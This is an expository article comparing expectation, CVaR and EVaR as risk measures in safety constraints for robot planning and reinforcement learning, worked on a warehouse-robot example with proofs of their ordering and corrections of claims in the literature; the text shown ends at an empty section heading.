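# Expectation, CVaR and EVaR: their order, and how to choose between them for safety constraints

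## Safety constraints and the risk measures used in them

In planning under uncertainty, a safety constraint limits some harmful quantity while the planner pursues another aim, such as speed. The planner can't know in advance how much harm a plan will do, but at best knows how likely each amount is. It therefore has to reduce a probability distribution to one number before comparing it with the limit. A function that does this is called a risk measure. The most familiar is the expectation, or mean. Two others, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), came from finance and operations research and depend mainly on the worst outcomes. Both are now regularly used in robotics and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act from rewards and costs.

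Suppose a warehouse robot can reach a shelf by two paths. The short one takes 20 seconds and squeezes past a steel pillar. The long one takes 60 seconds and goes nowhere near anything. Let X be the repair bill for the trip, in hundreds of dollars. On the short path X is 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.08 (the robot scrapes the pillar) and 100 with probability 0.02 (it hits the pillar head-on). On the long path X is always 0. The planner's problem is

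$$\min_{\pi}\ \text{travel time}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(X_\pi)\le d,$$

where π is the plan, $X_\pi$ the repair bill that goes with it, ρ a risk measure and d the limit. The long path meets the constraint whatever the measure, as long as d is not negative. Everything therefore hangs on the number that ρ assigns to the short path.

Research papers state the problem in much the same way. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) maximises expected reward while keeping the CVaR of a second quantity at or below a constant. In *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) use risk measures in both the objective and the constraints, and give fuel, communication and energy budgets as examples of what a constraint might cover. A planner could instead replace the constraint with a penalty for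 damage, added to the travel time. Somebody would then have to decide how many seconds of travel a given repair bill is worth, and Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, warn that this kind of soft constraint can be impractical.

### The measures, worked on one cost

The expectation E[X] is the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability. For the short path it is 0.90·0 + 0.08·10 + 0.02·100 = 2.8. The opposite extreme is the worst case, or essential supremum (ess sup), which is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability zero. For the short path it is 100.

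Neither the expectation nor the worst case suits most robots. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the average behaviour of a self-driving car is not to crash. They add that a car whose goal is never to crash would stay in the garage. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Risk-Aware Robotics*, that a rescue robot that refuses every risk may find no path through the rubble. The measures in between, such as CVaR and EVaR, need a tail level α between 0 and 1, which is the probability mass of the worst outcomes that the planner wants to consider. A smaller α is more cautious. With α = 0.05, for example, the planner considers the worst 5% of outcomes.

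The value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with probability at most α:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)=\min\{x:\ P(X>x)\le\alpha\}.$$

The robot's cost exceeds 0 with probability 0.10, which is more than α, and exceeds 10 with probability 0.02, which is less, so its VaR is 10. Requiring that the VaR be at most d is the same as requiring P(X > d) ≤ α, known as a chance constraint. This suits harms that either happen or don't, but it ignores how far the cost exceeds the threshold. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with two costs. The first is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second is 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3 their VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so a planner minimising VaR picks the second, despite the possible cost of ten billion.

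CVaR repairs this by averaging over the tail. It is the mean cost over the worst α share of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(X)\,du.$$

The worst 5 percent of trips contain all the crashes (2 percent) and enough of the scrapes to fill the remaining 3 percent, so the CVaR is (0.02·100 + 0.03·10)/0.05 = 46. Many texts, including those by Ahmadi and colleagues and by Akella and colleagues, describe CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. That is correct for a continuous cost, but for the robot it would include all the scrapes and give (0.08·10 + 0.02·100)/0.10 = 28, so a planner with a limit of 30 would wrongly accept the short path.

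There is a second formula for CVaR, and it is the one that solvers use:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{z}\Big\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[(X-z)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(X-z)^+$ is the part of the cost above z, or zero if the cost does not reach z. With a discrete cost the expression in braces consists of straight pieces that meet only at the possible costs, so it is enough to try those. At z = 0 it equals 0 + 2.8/0.05 = 56, at z = 10 it equals 10 + 1.8/0.05 = 46, and at z = 100 it equals 100. The minimum is 46 again, and the z that attains it is the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved the formula for losses whose distribution has no jumps. Its attraction is that nobody has to find the VaR first, since it drops out of the minimisation. Three years later Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*,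 extended the treatment to discrete losses like the robot's.

The entropic risk measure (ERM) does without a tail level and uses an exponential instead:

$$\text{ERM}_t(X)=\frac{1}{t}\ln E\big[e^{tX}\big],\qquad t>0.$$

The exponential inflates large costs far more than small ones, and the logarithm converts the average back to units of cost. With t = 0.05 the average is 0.90 + 0.08·1.65 + 0.02·148.4 = 4.00, and the ERM is 20·ln 4.00 = 27.7. The parameter t sets the degree of risk aversion, so the ERM approaches the expectation as t nears zero and the worst case as t grows very large. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) describes the ERM as difficult to interpret, and its level as hard to compare with those of VaR and CVaR, because t is not a probability.

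EVaR brings the tail level back:

$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(X)=\inf_{t>0}\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{E[e^{tX}]}{\alpha}=\inf_{t>0}\Big\{\text{ERM}_t(X)+\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{t}\Big\}.$$

The formula comes from the Chernoff inequality, $P(X\ge x)\le e^{-tx}E[e^{tX}]$, which holds for every t above 0. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for x gives, for each t, a level that the cost reaches with probability at most α. EVaR is the infimum of these levels over t, so it is the tightest upper bound on VaR that the Chernoff inequality can give. It is also an upper bound on CVaR. In the second form, EVaR is an ERM plus $\ln(1/\alpha)/t$, a term that grows as α shrinks, with t chosen to make the sum as small as possible. If $E[e^{tX}]$ is infinite for every t above 0, as it is for some heavy-tailed costs, EVaR is infinite too.

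For the robot, the minimum lies near t = 0.058 and the EVaR is 86.7, nearly double the CVaR. The gap is wide because the robot's cost is skewed, with a rare outcome far above all the others. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) gives closed forms for a normally distributed cost, where the measures are much closer together. At α = 0.05, the VaR is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, the CVaR 2.06 and the EVaR 2.45.

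For every cost with a finite mean, and every α between 0 and 1,

$$E[X]\ \le\ \text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\ \le\ \text{EVaR}_\alpha(X)\ \le\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}X,$$

and each link has a short proof. The robot's figures are 2.8, 46, 86.7 and 100. At α = 1 both CVaR and EVaR equal the expectation. As α shrinks they climb to the worst case, and for the short path they get there at α = 0.02, the probability of the crash. VaR never exceeds CVaR, but it has no fixed place relative to the expectation. If a crash costing 100 were the only possible mishap and had probability 0.03, the VaR at level 0.05 would be 0 and the expected cost 3.

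The order of the three measures affects which paths the constraint allows. With a limit of d = 50, the robot can squeeze past the pillar on the short path if the constraint uses the expectation or CVaR, but must go the long way round if it uses EVaR. At d = 30, the CVaR constraint also rules out the short path. The expectation constraint still permits it until d falls below 2.8.

### Coherence

A well-defined summary of a distribution can still be a poor measure of risk. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone applied these properties to robots by imagining a Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot can be deployed, its owner must deposit ρ(X), enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can pay for whatever goes wrong.

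Monotonicity requires that if one robot's cost is never higher than another's, its risk must be no higher either. The popular measure "mean plus variance" violates this. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with two controllers and four equally likely disturbances. The first controller's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. Mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimizing this measure would use the second controller, even though its cost is never lower and is sometimes higher.

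Translation invariance means that adding a constant c to the cost X also adds c to its risk: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. The planner can therefore read ρ(X) in the same units as the cost and compare it with d.

Positive homogeneity, ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ ≥ 0, means that changing units only multiplies the deposit by the conversion factor. Recording repair bills in cents makes the deposit a hundred times as large but doesn't change the decision.

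Subadditivity means that ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). The combined risk of two robots is therefore never greater than the sum of their separate risks, since one may do well while the other fails. Ahmadi and colleagues list convexity instead, which is equivalent to subadditivity when positive homogeneity holds.

The expectation, the worst case, CVaR and EVaR have all four properties. VaR lacks subadditivity. Suppose two robots work independently, each with a 3 percent chance of a crash costing 100 and no other mishaps. At α = 0.05, each robot alone has a VaR of 0. The chance of at least one crash between them is 1 − 0.97² = 0.059, which is above 0.05, so the pair has a VaR of 100. An agency that relied on VaR would require no deposit for either robot alone but a deposit of 100 for the pair. If it used CVaR, it would require 60 for each robot alone and 101.8 for the pair.

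The ERM is neither homogeneous nor subadditive. Recording the warehouse robot's bill in units of 50 dollars instead of 100 doubles every figure, but with t still at 0.05, the ERM rises from 27.7 to 121.8. Homogeneity would require it to double to 55.5, and subadditivity would require it to be no more than that, since doubling X is adding X to itself. Hau and colleagues prove that $\text{ERM}_t(\lambda X)=\lambda\,\text{ERM}_{\lambda t}(X)$, so a planner who changes the units must also change t to keep the same attitude to risk. EVaR does not have this problem because its definition already optimizes over every t.

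Majumdar and Pavone ask for two further properties. Law invariance means that two costs with the same distribution get the same deposit. Comonotone additivity means that when two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for their sum should equal the sum of their deposits, because neither cost can hedge the other. CVaR has both properties, but EVaR lacks comonotone additivity. In the warehouse robot example, suppose the owner pays the first 10 units of any repair bill and an insurer pays the excess, so that the two payments rise and fall together. At α = 0.05, the owner's share has an EVaR of 10 and the insurer's has an EVaR of 77.9. These add up to 87.9, but the whole bill has an EVaR of 86.7. The CVaRs of the two shares are 10 and 36, which add up to the whole bill's CVaR of 46 found above.

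So anyone who accepts their full list of properties has a reason to prefer CVaR to EVaR, though not a strong one. The discrepancy in the example is little over one percent, and Majumdar and Pavone doubt whether the two properties about combining risks mean much in low-level control. They describe a humanoid robot with one penalty for a tilting torso and another for a straying gaze. The two tasks cannot run separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would refer to.

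### Costs or rewards, tail mass or confidence

Papers differ in how they write the level and in whether larger values of X are bad or good, so a reader who carries a formula from one paper to another can turn a strict constraint into a lax one without noticing. Some authors write the level as the tail mass α, others as the confidence 1 − α. If a planner mistakes a tail mass of 0.05 for a confidence, CVaR becomes the average over the worst 95 percent of trips, and the robot's CVaR drops from 46 to 2.9.

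The wording around a CVaR formula doesn't reliably show whether its level is a tail mass or a confidence. Ahmadi and colleagues call their ε a "confidence level", although their formula uses it as a tail mass, and Majumdar and Pavone describe CVaR as a mean over the "upper (1−α)-tail" beside a formula that averages over the top α. The fraction in front of the expectation or integral is a safer guide, since it is 1/α for a tail mass α and 1/(1 − β) for a confidence β. Another check is the level at which CVaR equals the expected cost, which is 1 for a tail mass and 0 for a confidence.

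Much of the reinforcement learning literature measures a reward R instead of X. Setting R = −X converts between the two conventions and reverses every inequality. For the short path, the reward has an EVaR of −86.7, a CVaR of −46 and an expectation of −2.8, so EVaR is the smallest of the three but still the most cautious. The constraint becomes ρ(R) ≥ −d, and the infimum in the definition of EVaR becomes a supremum. Hau and colleagues use this convention, as does *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), in which EVaR is therefore a lower bound on VaR.

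| Work | X is a | Level in its notation | Tail level α equals | Watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999 paper | loss | β, a confidence (0.90, 0.95, 0.99) | 1 − β | the letter α stands for the threshold that a loss may exceed |
| Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti | loss | subscript 1 − α, a confidence | α | "confidence level 1 − α" and "risk level α" are the same setting |
| Majumdar and Pavone | cost | α, tail mass | α | the words say (1 − α)-tail |
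| Ahmadi and colleagues | cost | ε, tail mass | ε | the name "confidence level" |
| Akella and colleagues | cost | β, tail mass | β | β means the opposite in the 1999 paper |
| Hau and colleagues | reward | β, a confidence | 1 − β | inequalities reversed; the letter α is the ERM's t |
| *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* | reward | α, tail mass | α | inequalities reversed; its β is a negative t |

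Experts make this mistake too. The 2021 paper by Ahmadi and colleagues works with a cost, and its formulas for CVaR and EVaR are correct for a cost. But it gives the essential infimum, which is the best case, as the limit of both measures as ε goes to 0, the cautious end. The limit should be the essential supremum, the worst case. For the warehouse robot, the infimum is 0 and the supremum is 100. A constraint built on the infimum would admit any plan that had some chance of costing nothing, so the most cautious setting would be the most permissive. Hau and colleagues also give the essential infimum, but correctly, because their X is a reward and its smallest value is the worst. The 2024 survey by Akella and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2021 paper, gives the supremum.

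### Where the measures came from

Artzner and colleagues wrote about financial markets, examining the rules that regulators and exchanges applied at the time and quantile-based methods such as VaR. In their first CVaR paper, published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced the minimisation formula, which with sampled scenarios can turn the choice of a portfolio into a linear program. They tried it on a mix of the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-cap stocks. The average of the losses beyond the VaR was already known as mean excess loss, mean shortfall or tail VaR. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international guidelines for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR for assessing market risk.

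EVaR is newer than CVaR. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it at a conference in 2011 and presented it in full the next year. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) showed that a broad class of optimisation problems that are intractable with CVaR can be solved efficiently with EVaR. The name comes from a link to relative entropy, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

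Roboticists had long used chance constraints to plan motion around obstacles when Majumdar and Pavone proposed in 2017 that they adopt the axioms for risk measures from finance. Majumdar and Pavone thought regulators might one day prescribe risk measures for autonomous cars and drones. Ahmadi and colleagues used CVaR and EVaR in constraints on sequences of decisions, and in 2024 Akella and colleagues surveyed uses of risk measures in planning, control and verification, with case studies that include robots underground. The quantity being limited need not be money. In one example from the survey, it is minus the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, so a CVaR limit of −0.5 metres keeps the average distance, over the worst α share of outcomes, at half a metre or more.

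## Why expectation, CVaR and EVaR always come in that order

A planner's probabilities may be wrong. If the robot's crash probability of 0.02 came from a few hundred test runs, the true figure could easily be higher. We can therefore ask how large the expected repair bill could be if the true distribution were some Q instead of the planner's distribution P. The expectation, CVaR and EVaR each give the largest expected bill over a set of allowed Q, and each set is wider than the one before, so the measures always come in that order. The order also follows from a single inequality about the exponential function, without using alternative distributions.

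### Proof by risk envelopes

Under mild technical conditions, every coherent risk measure is the largest expected cost over some set of distributions:

$$\rho(X)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}E_Q[X].$$

The set 𝒬 is the measure's risk envelope. Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, trace this representation to Freddy Delbaen, one of the authors of the original paper on coherence. To compare Q with P, divide the probability that Q gives each outcome by the probability that P gives it. The ratio is the density dQ/dP, and its average under P is always 1. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm under Q:

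$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=E_Q\Big[\ln\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big].$$

| Measure | Distributions Q in the envelope |
|---|---|
| Expectation | P alone |
| CVaR | every Q with dQ/dP ≤ 1/α at every outcome |
| EVaR | every Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1/α) |
| Worst case | every Q that gives no weight to outcomes P rules out |

Each envelope contains the one above it. P has density 1 everywhere, which is no more than 1/α, so P belongs to the CVaR envelope. If Q is in the CVaR envelope, ln(dQ/dP) is at most ln(1/α) at every outcome, so its average under Q is also at most ln(1/α). That average is the KL divergence, so Q belongs to the EVaR envelope. The worst-case envelope contains every Q under consideration. Since a supremum over a larger set cannot be smaller, the four measures come in the order of the table.

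For the warehouse robot at α = 0.05, the distributions that attain each value are easy to write down.

| Measure | No damage (0) | Scrape (10) | Crash (100) | Largest dQ/dP | KL(Q‖P) | Expected cost under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| CVaR | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.41 | 46 |
| EVaR | 0.116 | 0.018 | 0.865 | 43.3 | 3.00 | 86.7 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 3.91 | 100 |

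The CVaR envelope allows no probability to grow by more than a factor of 20. The crash probability can therefore reach at most 0.40, and the rest of the probability has to go to the scrapes. The EVaR envelope limits only the KL divergence, which is an average, to ln 20 = 3.00, so the crash probability can grow by a factor of 43 as long as Q leaves some weight on the uneventful trips. Making a crash certain would need a KL divergence of 3.91, which is over the limit.

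The proof relies on the table of envelopes, and the CVaR row takes two lines to check. For any threshold z and any Q with density at most 1/α,

$$E_Q[X]\ \le\ z+E_Q\big[(X-z)^+\big]\ \le\ z+\frac1\alpha E\big[(X-z)^+\big],$$

and the smallest value of the right-hand side over z is the CVaR. The Q that puts density 1/α on the worst α share of outcomes, and 0 on the rest, reaches it. For the EVaR row, Jensen's inequality gives, for every Q and every t above 0,

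$$t\,E_Q[X]\ \le\ \ln E\big[e^{tX}\big]+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

If the KL divergence is at most ln(1/α), dividing by t gives E_Q[X] ≤ (1/t) ln(E[exp(tX)]/α) for every t > 0, so E_Q[X] is at most the EVaR.

That argument is enough to prove the order. Showing that distributions in the EVaR envelope actually reach the EVaR is harder. Ahmadi-Javid's original paper did so for bounded costs, and his *Addendum to: Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) extended the result to every cost whose moment-generating function is finite everywhere. In *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (2015), Delbaen noted that the original argument also needs the sets of distributions within a given KL divergence of P to be weakly compact, a condition missing from the original paper. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives both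 envelopes side by side for rewards, where the worst expected reward is an infimum.

The envelopes also give the tail level α a second meaning. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) points out that choosing α for EVaR is the same as choosing a radius, ln(1/α), around the planner's distribution. A planner who can say how much to trust the model could use that to set α, without any view about tails.

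Pichler and Schlotter go further and place CVaR and EVaR at two points of one family. Write Z for the density dQ/dP. The Rényi entropy of order q is

$$H_q(Z)=\frac{1}{q-1}\ln E\big[Z^q\big].$$

As q approaches 1, H_q(Z) becomes the KL divergence, and as q grows without bound, it becomes the logarithm of the largest density. So the CVaR and EVaR envelopes both have the form H_q(Z) ≤ ln(1/α), with q infinite for CVaR and q = 1 for EVaR. Pichler and Schlotter prove that H_q never decreases as q grows, so the limit is harder to meet at higher orders, which again puts CVaR below EVaR. Every order in between gives another coherent measure, whose value lies between CVaR and EVaR. At q = 2, the limit is E[Z²] ≤ 1/α, and the robot's risk is 64.5.

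*Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (2026) defines a "Total-Value-at-Risk" and uses Pinsker's inequality to prove that, in cost terms, it is never smaller than EVaR. Pinsker's inequality bounds the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions by the square root of twice their KL divergence. At α = 0.05 that bound is 2.45, but the sum can never exceed 2, so the inequality adds no restriction. It restricts anything only when α is above about 0.135, a laxer level than most safety constraints would use.

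### Proof from one inequality

For every real number y, exp(y) ≥ 1 + y. Putting y = tu − 1, with t above 0, gives exp(tu − 1) ≥ tu. The exponential is also positive, so

$$(u)^+\ \le\ \frac{e^{tu-1}}{t}.$$

The left side is a hinge, flat at zero and then rising in a straight line. The right side is a smooth curve above it that touches it once, at u = 1/t. Replace u by X − z and put the inequality into the minimisation formula for CVaR. For every z and every t above 0,

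$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\ \le\ z+\frac{1}{\alpha t}E\big[e^{t(X-z)-1}\big].$$

The right side is smallest at z = (1/t)(ln(E[exp(tX)]/α) − 1), where its second term equals 1/t. The sum is then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\ \le\ \frac1t\ln\frac{E[e^{tX}]}{\alpha}.$$

This holds for every t above 0, so it holds for the infimum over t, which is the EVaR. If the moment-generating function is infinite for every t above 0, the EVaR is infinite, so the inequality holds automatically.

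Because 1/α ≥ 1, the quantity z + (X − z)⁺/α is at least X for every z. Taking expectations and then the minimum over z gives E[X] ≤ CVaR. If X never exceeds s, then E[exp(tX)] ≤ exp(ts), so the EVaR is at most s + ln(1/α)/t for every t > 0. The second term vanishes as t grows, so the EVaR is at most s.

For the robot, the best t for EVaR is 0.058, which corresponds to a threshold z of 69.5. The CVaR formula gives 81.7 at that threshold, compared with 46 at its own best threshold of 10. Replacing the hinge with the exponential raises 81.7 to 86.7. So most of the gap between CVaR and EVaR comes from the threshold, which the exponential moves much closer to the crash.

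### What "tightest" means

The Chernoff inequality, from which the EVaR formula comes, is itself Markov's inequality applied to exp(tX). Markov's inequality says that a variable that is never negative reaches a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. For each t, the result is an upper bound on the VaR,

$$x_t=\frac1t\ln\frac{E[e^{tX}]}{\alpha},$$

and EVaR is the infimum of x_t over t. Ahmadi-Javid described it as the tightest possible upper bound obtained from the Chernoff inequality, and the last five words matter. The robot's cost reaches 86.7 with probability 0.02, well short of the 0.05 that the inequality permits, and its VaR is only 10.

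Later papers sometimes drop the qualification. *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, 2020) keeps it, describing a bound "in the sense of the Chernoff inequality". *Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (2022), by the same three researchers, calls EVaR "the tightest upper bound for VaR and CVaR". *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) calls it the "tightest coherent upper bound" on CVaR, but also uses the accurate term, a "Chernoff-style" bound.

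The stronger claim is false because CVaR is itself coherent, so the tightest coherent upper bound on CVaR is CVaR. EVaR isn't the tightest even among other measures, since the order-2 measure above is coherent, never falls below CVaR, and gives the robot 64.5 instead of 86.7. The claim also fails for VaR. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti cite Delbaen's result that CVaR is the smallest law-invariant coherent measure that never falls below VaR. CVaR is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants a coherent substitute for a chance constraint. Reasons to use EVaR instead include ease of computation and doubts about the model.

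### When the measures coincide

At α = 1, CVaR and EVaR both equal the expectation, provided the moment-generating function is finite for some t above 0. The CVaR envelope then allows no density above 1, and since densities average 1, only P qualifies. The EVaR envelope requires a KL divergence of 0, which also leaves only P. If the moment-generating function is infinite for every t above 0, the EVaR formula gives infinity even at α = 1. As α shrinks towards 0, the VaR approaches the worst case, and so do CVaR and EVaR, because they lie between the VaR and the worst case.

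In between, the exponential proof shows when CVaR and EVaR are equal. The curve touches the hinge at a single point, so if some finite t attains the infimum in the EVaR formula, CVaR is strictly smaller than EVaR unless the cost is constant. Equality is therefore possible only if the infimum lies at infinite t. Suppose the largest cost is s and it has probability p. Then E[exp(tX)] is at least p·exp(ts), and

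$$x_t\ \ge\ s+\frac{\ln(p/\alpha)}{t}.$$

If p is at least α, no t brings x_t below s, so the EVaR is s. The worst α share of outcomes is then entirely the worst outcome, so the CVaR is s too. If p is smaller than α, some finite t gives an x_t below the limit, and the two measures differ. So if α is below 1 and the EVaR is finite, CVaR and EVaR are equal exactly when the worst outcome has probability at least α, and both then equal that outcome.

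That contradicts a claim in the 2020 paper by Dixit and colleagues, who write that EVaR and CVaR are equal "only if there are no losses" below the VaR. Take a cost of 5 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, at α = 0.05. The cost exceeds 5 with probability 0.1, which is more than α, so the VaR is 10. The worst 5 percent of outcomes all cost 10, so the CVaR is 10. For EVaR,

$$x_t=10+\frac1t\ln\big(2+18e^{-5t}\big),$$

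which falls to 10 as t grows. All three measures equal 10, yet nine outcomes in ten are losses below the VaR.

The claim is partly true. Dixit and colleagues add "X → −∞" in brackets and cite Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, who take a continuous cost and subtract a constant M from every outcome below the VaR. This leaves CVaR unchanged, however large M is, but lowers EVaR. As M grows without limit, the contribution of those outcomes to E[exp(tX)] goes to zero. What remains, divided by α, is the average of exp(tX) over the tail, and the infimum over t then gives the tail's mean, which is the CVaR. Removing everything below the VaR is therefore one way to make CVaR and EVaR equal, but not the only way. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti also say that EVaR is "always larger" than CVaR at the same level, but by their own next remark, every measure bounded below by VaR equals the worst case when VaR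 does, so CVaR and EVaR are equal in that case. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) makes a similar mistake by printing the order, in its reversed convention, with strict inequality signs.

In the robot example too, the EVaR is sensitive to ordinary outcomes. If every uneventful trip had a cost of 9 instead of 0, the EVaR would rise from 86.7 to 87.8, while the CVaR would stay at 46.

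Costs with only two values, such as a collision indicator that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, reach the worst case often enough to matter in practice. Delbaen worked out this case for gains. In cost terms, if a collision has probability p below α, the EVaR is the solution q above p of

$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\ln\frac1\alpha.$$

At tail level α = 0.05, a collision probability of 0.01 gives the collision indicator a CVaR of 0.20 and an EVaR of 0.77. A probability of 0.03 gives 0.60 and 0.93, and for probabilities of 0.05 or more both are 1. With a limit of 0.5 on the risk measure, CVaR allows collision probabilities up to 0.025, while EVaR allows them only up to about 0.0006, which is about 40 times lower.

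### What the chain does not order

VaR can be above or below the expectation. If a crash is the only possible mishap and its probability is below α, VaR is 0 while the expected cost is positive. Figure captions in both motion-planning papers by Dixit and colleagues nevertheless put VaR above the expectation. From lowest to highest, the 2020 caption gives expectation, VaR, CVaR, EVaR, and the 2022 caption gives expectation, VaR, EVaR. That order holds for many distributions, including a normal cost with α at or below 0.5, and may well hold for the curve in the drawing. It fails for rare, severe harms, which are the usual reason for having a safety constraint. A reader who relied on either caption would wrongly conclude that a chance constraint also keeps the expected cost within the limit, when a plan with a VaR of 0 can have an arbitrarily large expected cost if the cost of a collision is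 high enough.

The entropic risk measure (ERM) has no fixed place in this order either. It rises from the expectation to the worst case as t grows, so it passes CVaR and EVaR on the way, unless they already equal one of those ends. For a normal cost with standard deviation σ, the ERM is tσ²/2 above the mean. At α = 0.05, it passes the CVaR at t = 4.13/σ and the EVaR at t = 4.90/σ. For the robot, it passes them at t = 0.072 and t = 0.295, so at t = 0.05 the ERM is 27.7, below both. The ERM with a given t can therefore be stricter than CVaR for one cost and laxer for another. For the normal cost, the term ln(1/α)/t that EVaR adds to the ERM is, at the best t, exactly half the distance between the mean and the EVaR.

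Another limitation is that the chain holds at one tail level at a time. The robot's CVaR at α = 0.02 is 100, which exceeds its EVaR of 86.7 at α = 0.05. Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*, computed the smallest achievable risk for a simulated rover crossing a grid, where hitting an obstacle costs 5 and any other cell short of the goal costs 1. They applied each measure afresh at every step, which keeps the order intact. On a 10 × 10 grid the results were:

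| Measure | Tail level 0.7 | Tail level 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 27.31 | 27.31 |
| CVaR | 35.72 | 43.86 |
| EVaR | 41.31 | 48.73 |

The expectation has no tail level, so its value is the same in both columns. The order holds within each column, but the CVaR at 0.3 is larger than the EVaR at 0.7. On the 4 × 5 and 10 × 20 grids, the EVaR at 0.7 was larger. So readers learn little about how strict a constraint is from knowing that it uses EVaR, unless they also know the level.

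The order is guaranteed only when all three measures are applied to the same cost. Suppose a third path always scratches the robot's paint, at a fixed cost of 50. Its expectation, CVaR and EVaR are all 50, so its expected cost exceeds the short path's CVaR of 46. The third path is riskier than the short path by expectation and CVaR, but much less risky by EVaR, 50 against 86.7.

For any single plan, though, meeting an EVaR limit guarantees meeting the same limit on CVaR at the same α, which in turn guarantees meeting the same limit on the expectation. For this reason, *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* describes EVaR-feasible solutions as "conservative certificates" for CVaR constraints. As the planner moves from expectation to CVaR to EVaR, the set of permitted plans can only shrink or stay the same, so the best achievable travel time can only get longer or stay the same.

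## Checking the tail of the cost before choosing a measure

If a cost has infinite EVaR, it violates the constraint that EVaR be at most d for every finite d. If every available plan has such a cost, no plan satisfies the constraint. CVaR and the expectation can also be infinite, but for fewer costs. So before choosing a measure, we need to know how quickly the probability of a very large cost falls as the cost grows.

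### What each measure needs

For a cost with a lower bound, such as a repair bill, the expectation and CVaR are both finite if and only if the average excess over a threshold, E[(X − z)⁺], is finite. EVaR requires the stronger condition that the moment-generating function be finite for some t above 0, which holds exactly when the probability of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast in x.

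The risk envelope shows why. Take a cost that is never negative and a level x that it exceeds with some probability no larger than α. Build an alternative distribution Q that, with weight w, draws only from the outcomes above x, and otherwise draws from the planner's P as usual. Its KL divergence from P is at most w·ln(1/P(X > x)). EVaR allows a divergence of ln(1/α), so w can be as large as the ratio of the two logarithms, and the expected cost under Q is at least w times x. Therefore

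$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(X)\ \ge\ x\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\ln\big(1/P(X>x)\big)}.$$

The lower bound on EVaR grows in proportion to the damage x, but rarity reduces it only through ln(1/P(X > x)). If that logarithm grows more slowly than x, the bound grows without limit and EVaR is infinite. CVaR can't multiply any probability by more than 1/α, so outcomes above x get a weight of at most P(X > x)/α. If the mean is finite, x times that weight goes to zero as x grows.

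A bounded cost always passes the test because all three measures are finite, so the only question is what each one leaves out. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) evaluates simulated robots whose cost counts yes/no violations, such as exceeding a speed threshold, over an episode of at most 1,000 steps. In the paper's example, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the paper's budget of 25, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. The EVaR at that level is also 100, because the worst outcome has probability α.

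### Closed forms and a comparison

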